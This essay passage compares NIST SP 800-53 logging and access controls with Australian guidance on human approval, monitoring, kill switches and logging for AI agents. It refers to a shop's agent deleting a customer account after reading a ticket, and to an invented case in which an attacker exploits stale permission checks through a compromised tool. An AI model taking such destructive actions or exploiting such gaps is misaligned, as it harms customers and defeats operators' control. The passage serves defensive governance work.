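US federal agencies choose their security controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53. It lists logging controls and access controls in separate families.

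In the audit family, control AU-3 requires records to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. AU-6 requires someone to review the records, and AU-9 requires them to be protected from unauthorised changes and deletion. In the access-control family, AC-3 requires the system to enforce approved permissions. If the shop were a federal agency, a perfect record of the agent deleting account 311 could satisfy AU-3, but AC-3 would still require the database to refuse the deletion if the agent lacked permission.

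The families also overlap. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails and lets the agency choose any further response, such as shutting the system down. An agency could use this to stop an agent whenever its actions can't be logged. An optional addition to AC-3 lets people in certain roles override an access rule if the system logs the override, which resembles Povey's optimistic security.

NIST published this version of the catalogue before language-model agents were common. AU-3's basic list doesn't expressly include the text that led to an action, so an agency could satisfy it with a record of the deletion that omits ticket 4812. An agency that wants that text recorded would have to add the requirement itself.

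### Official guidance on agents

The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners applies the same division to agents. It recommends human control at three stages: approval before important decisions, monitoring and interruption during a task, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Under the guidance, agents shouldn't carry out high-impact actions without human approval, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. The guidance separately recommends comprehensive logging.

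In one of the agencies' invented cases, which closely resembles the shop, an agent handles support tickets and looks up account information. It checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result, so an attacker who compromises a connected scheduling tool can use sensitive account functions. The agencies suggest that a central policy service check identity and permission for every request. A log of the start-up check would show that the system had allowed the access, but it would not stop the attacker.

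Other Australian guidance makes a similar distinction. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed human approval for high-impact actions and comprehensive logging as separate measures. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for the Australian government, calls for kill switches to halt agents, rollback to restore a safe state, and secure logs.

These documents treat approval and logging as separate measures. The ISACA contributor goes further, arguing that one can't replace the other and predicting that auditors will ask whether a company could enforce its rules at the moment of decision. This is one practitioner's forecast, and the article cites no audits to support it.

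The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that advice, the shop probably shouldn't let its agent delete live customer accounts, however good its log is.
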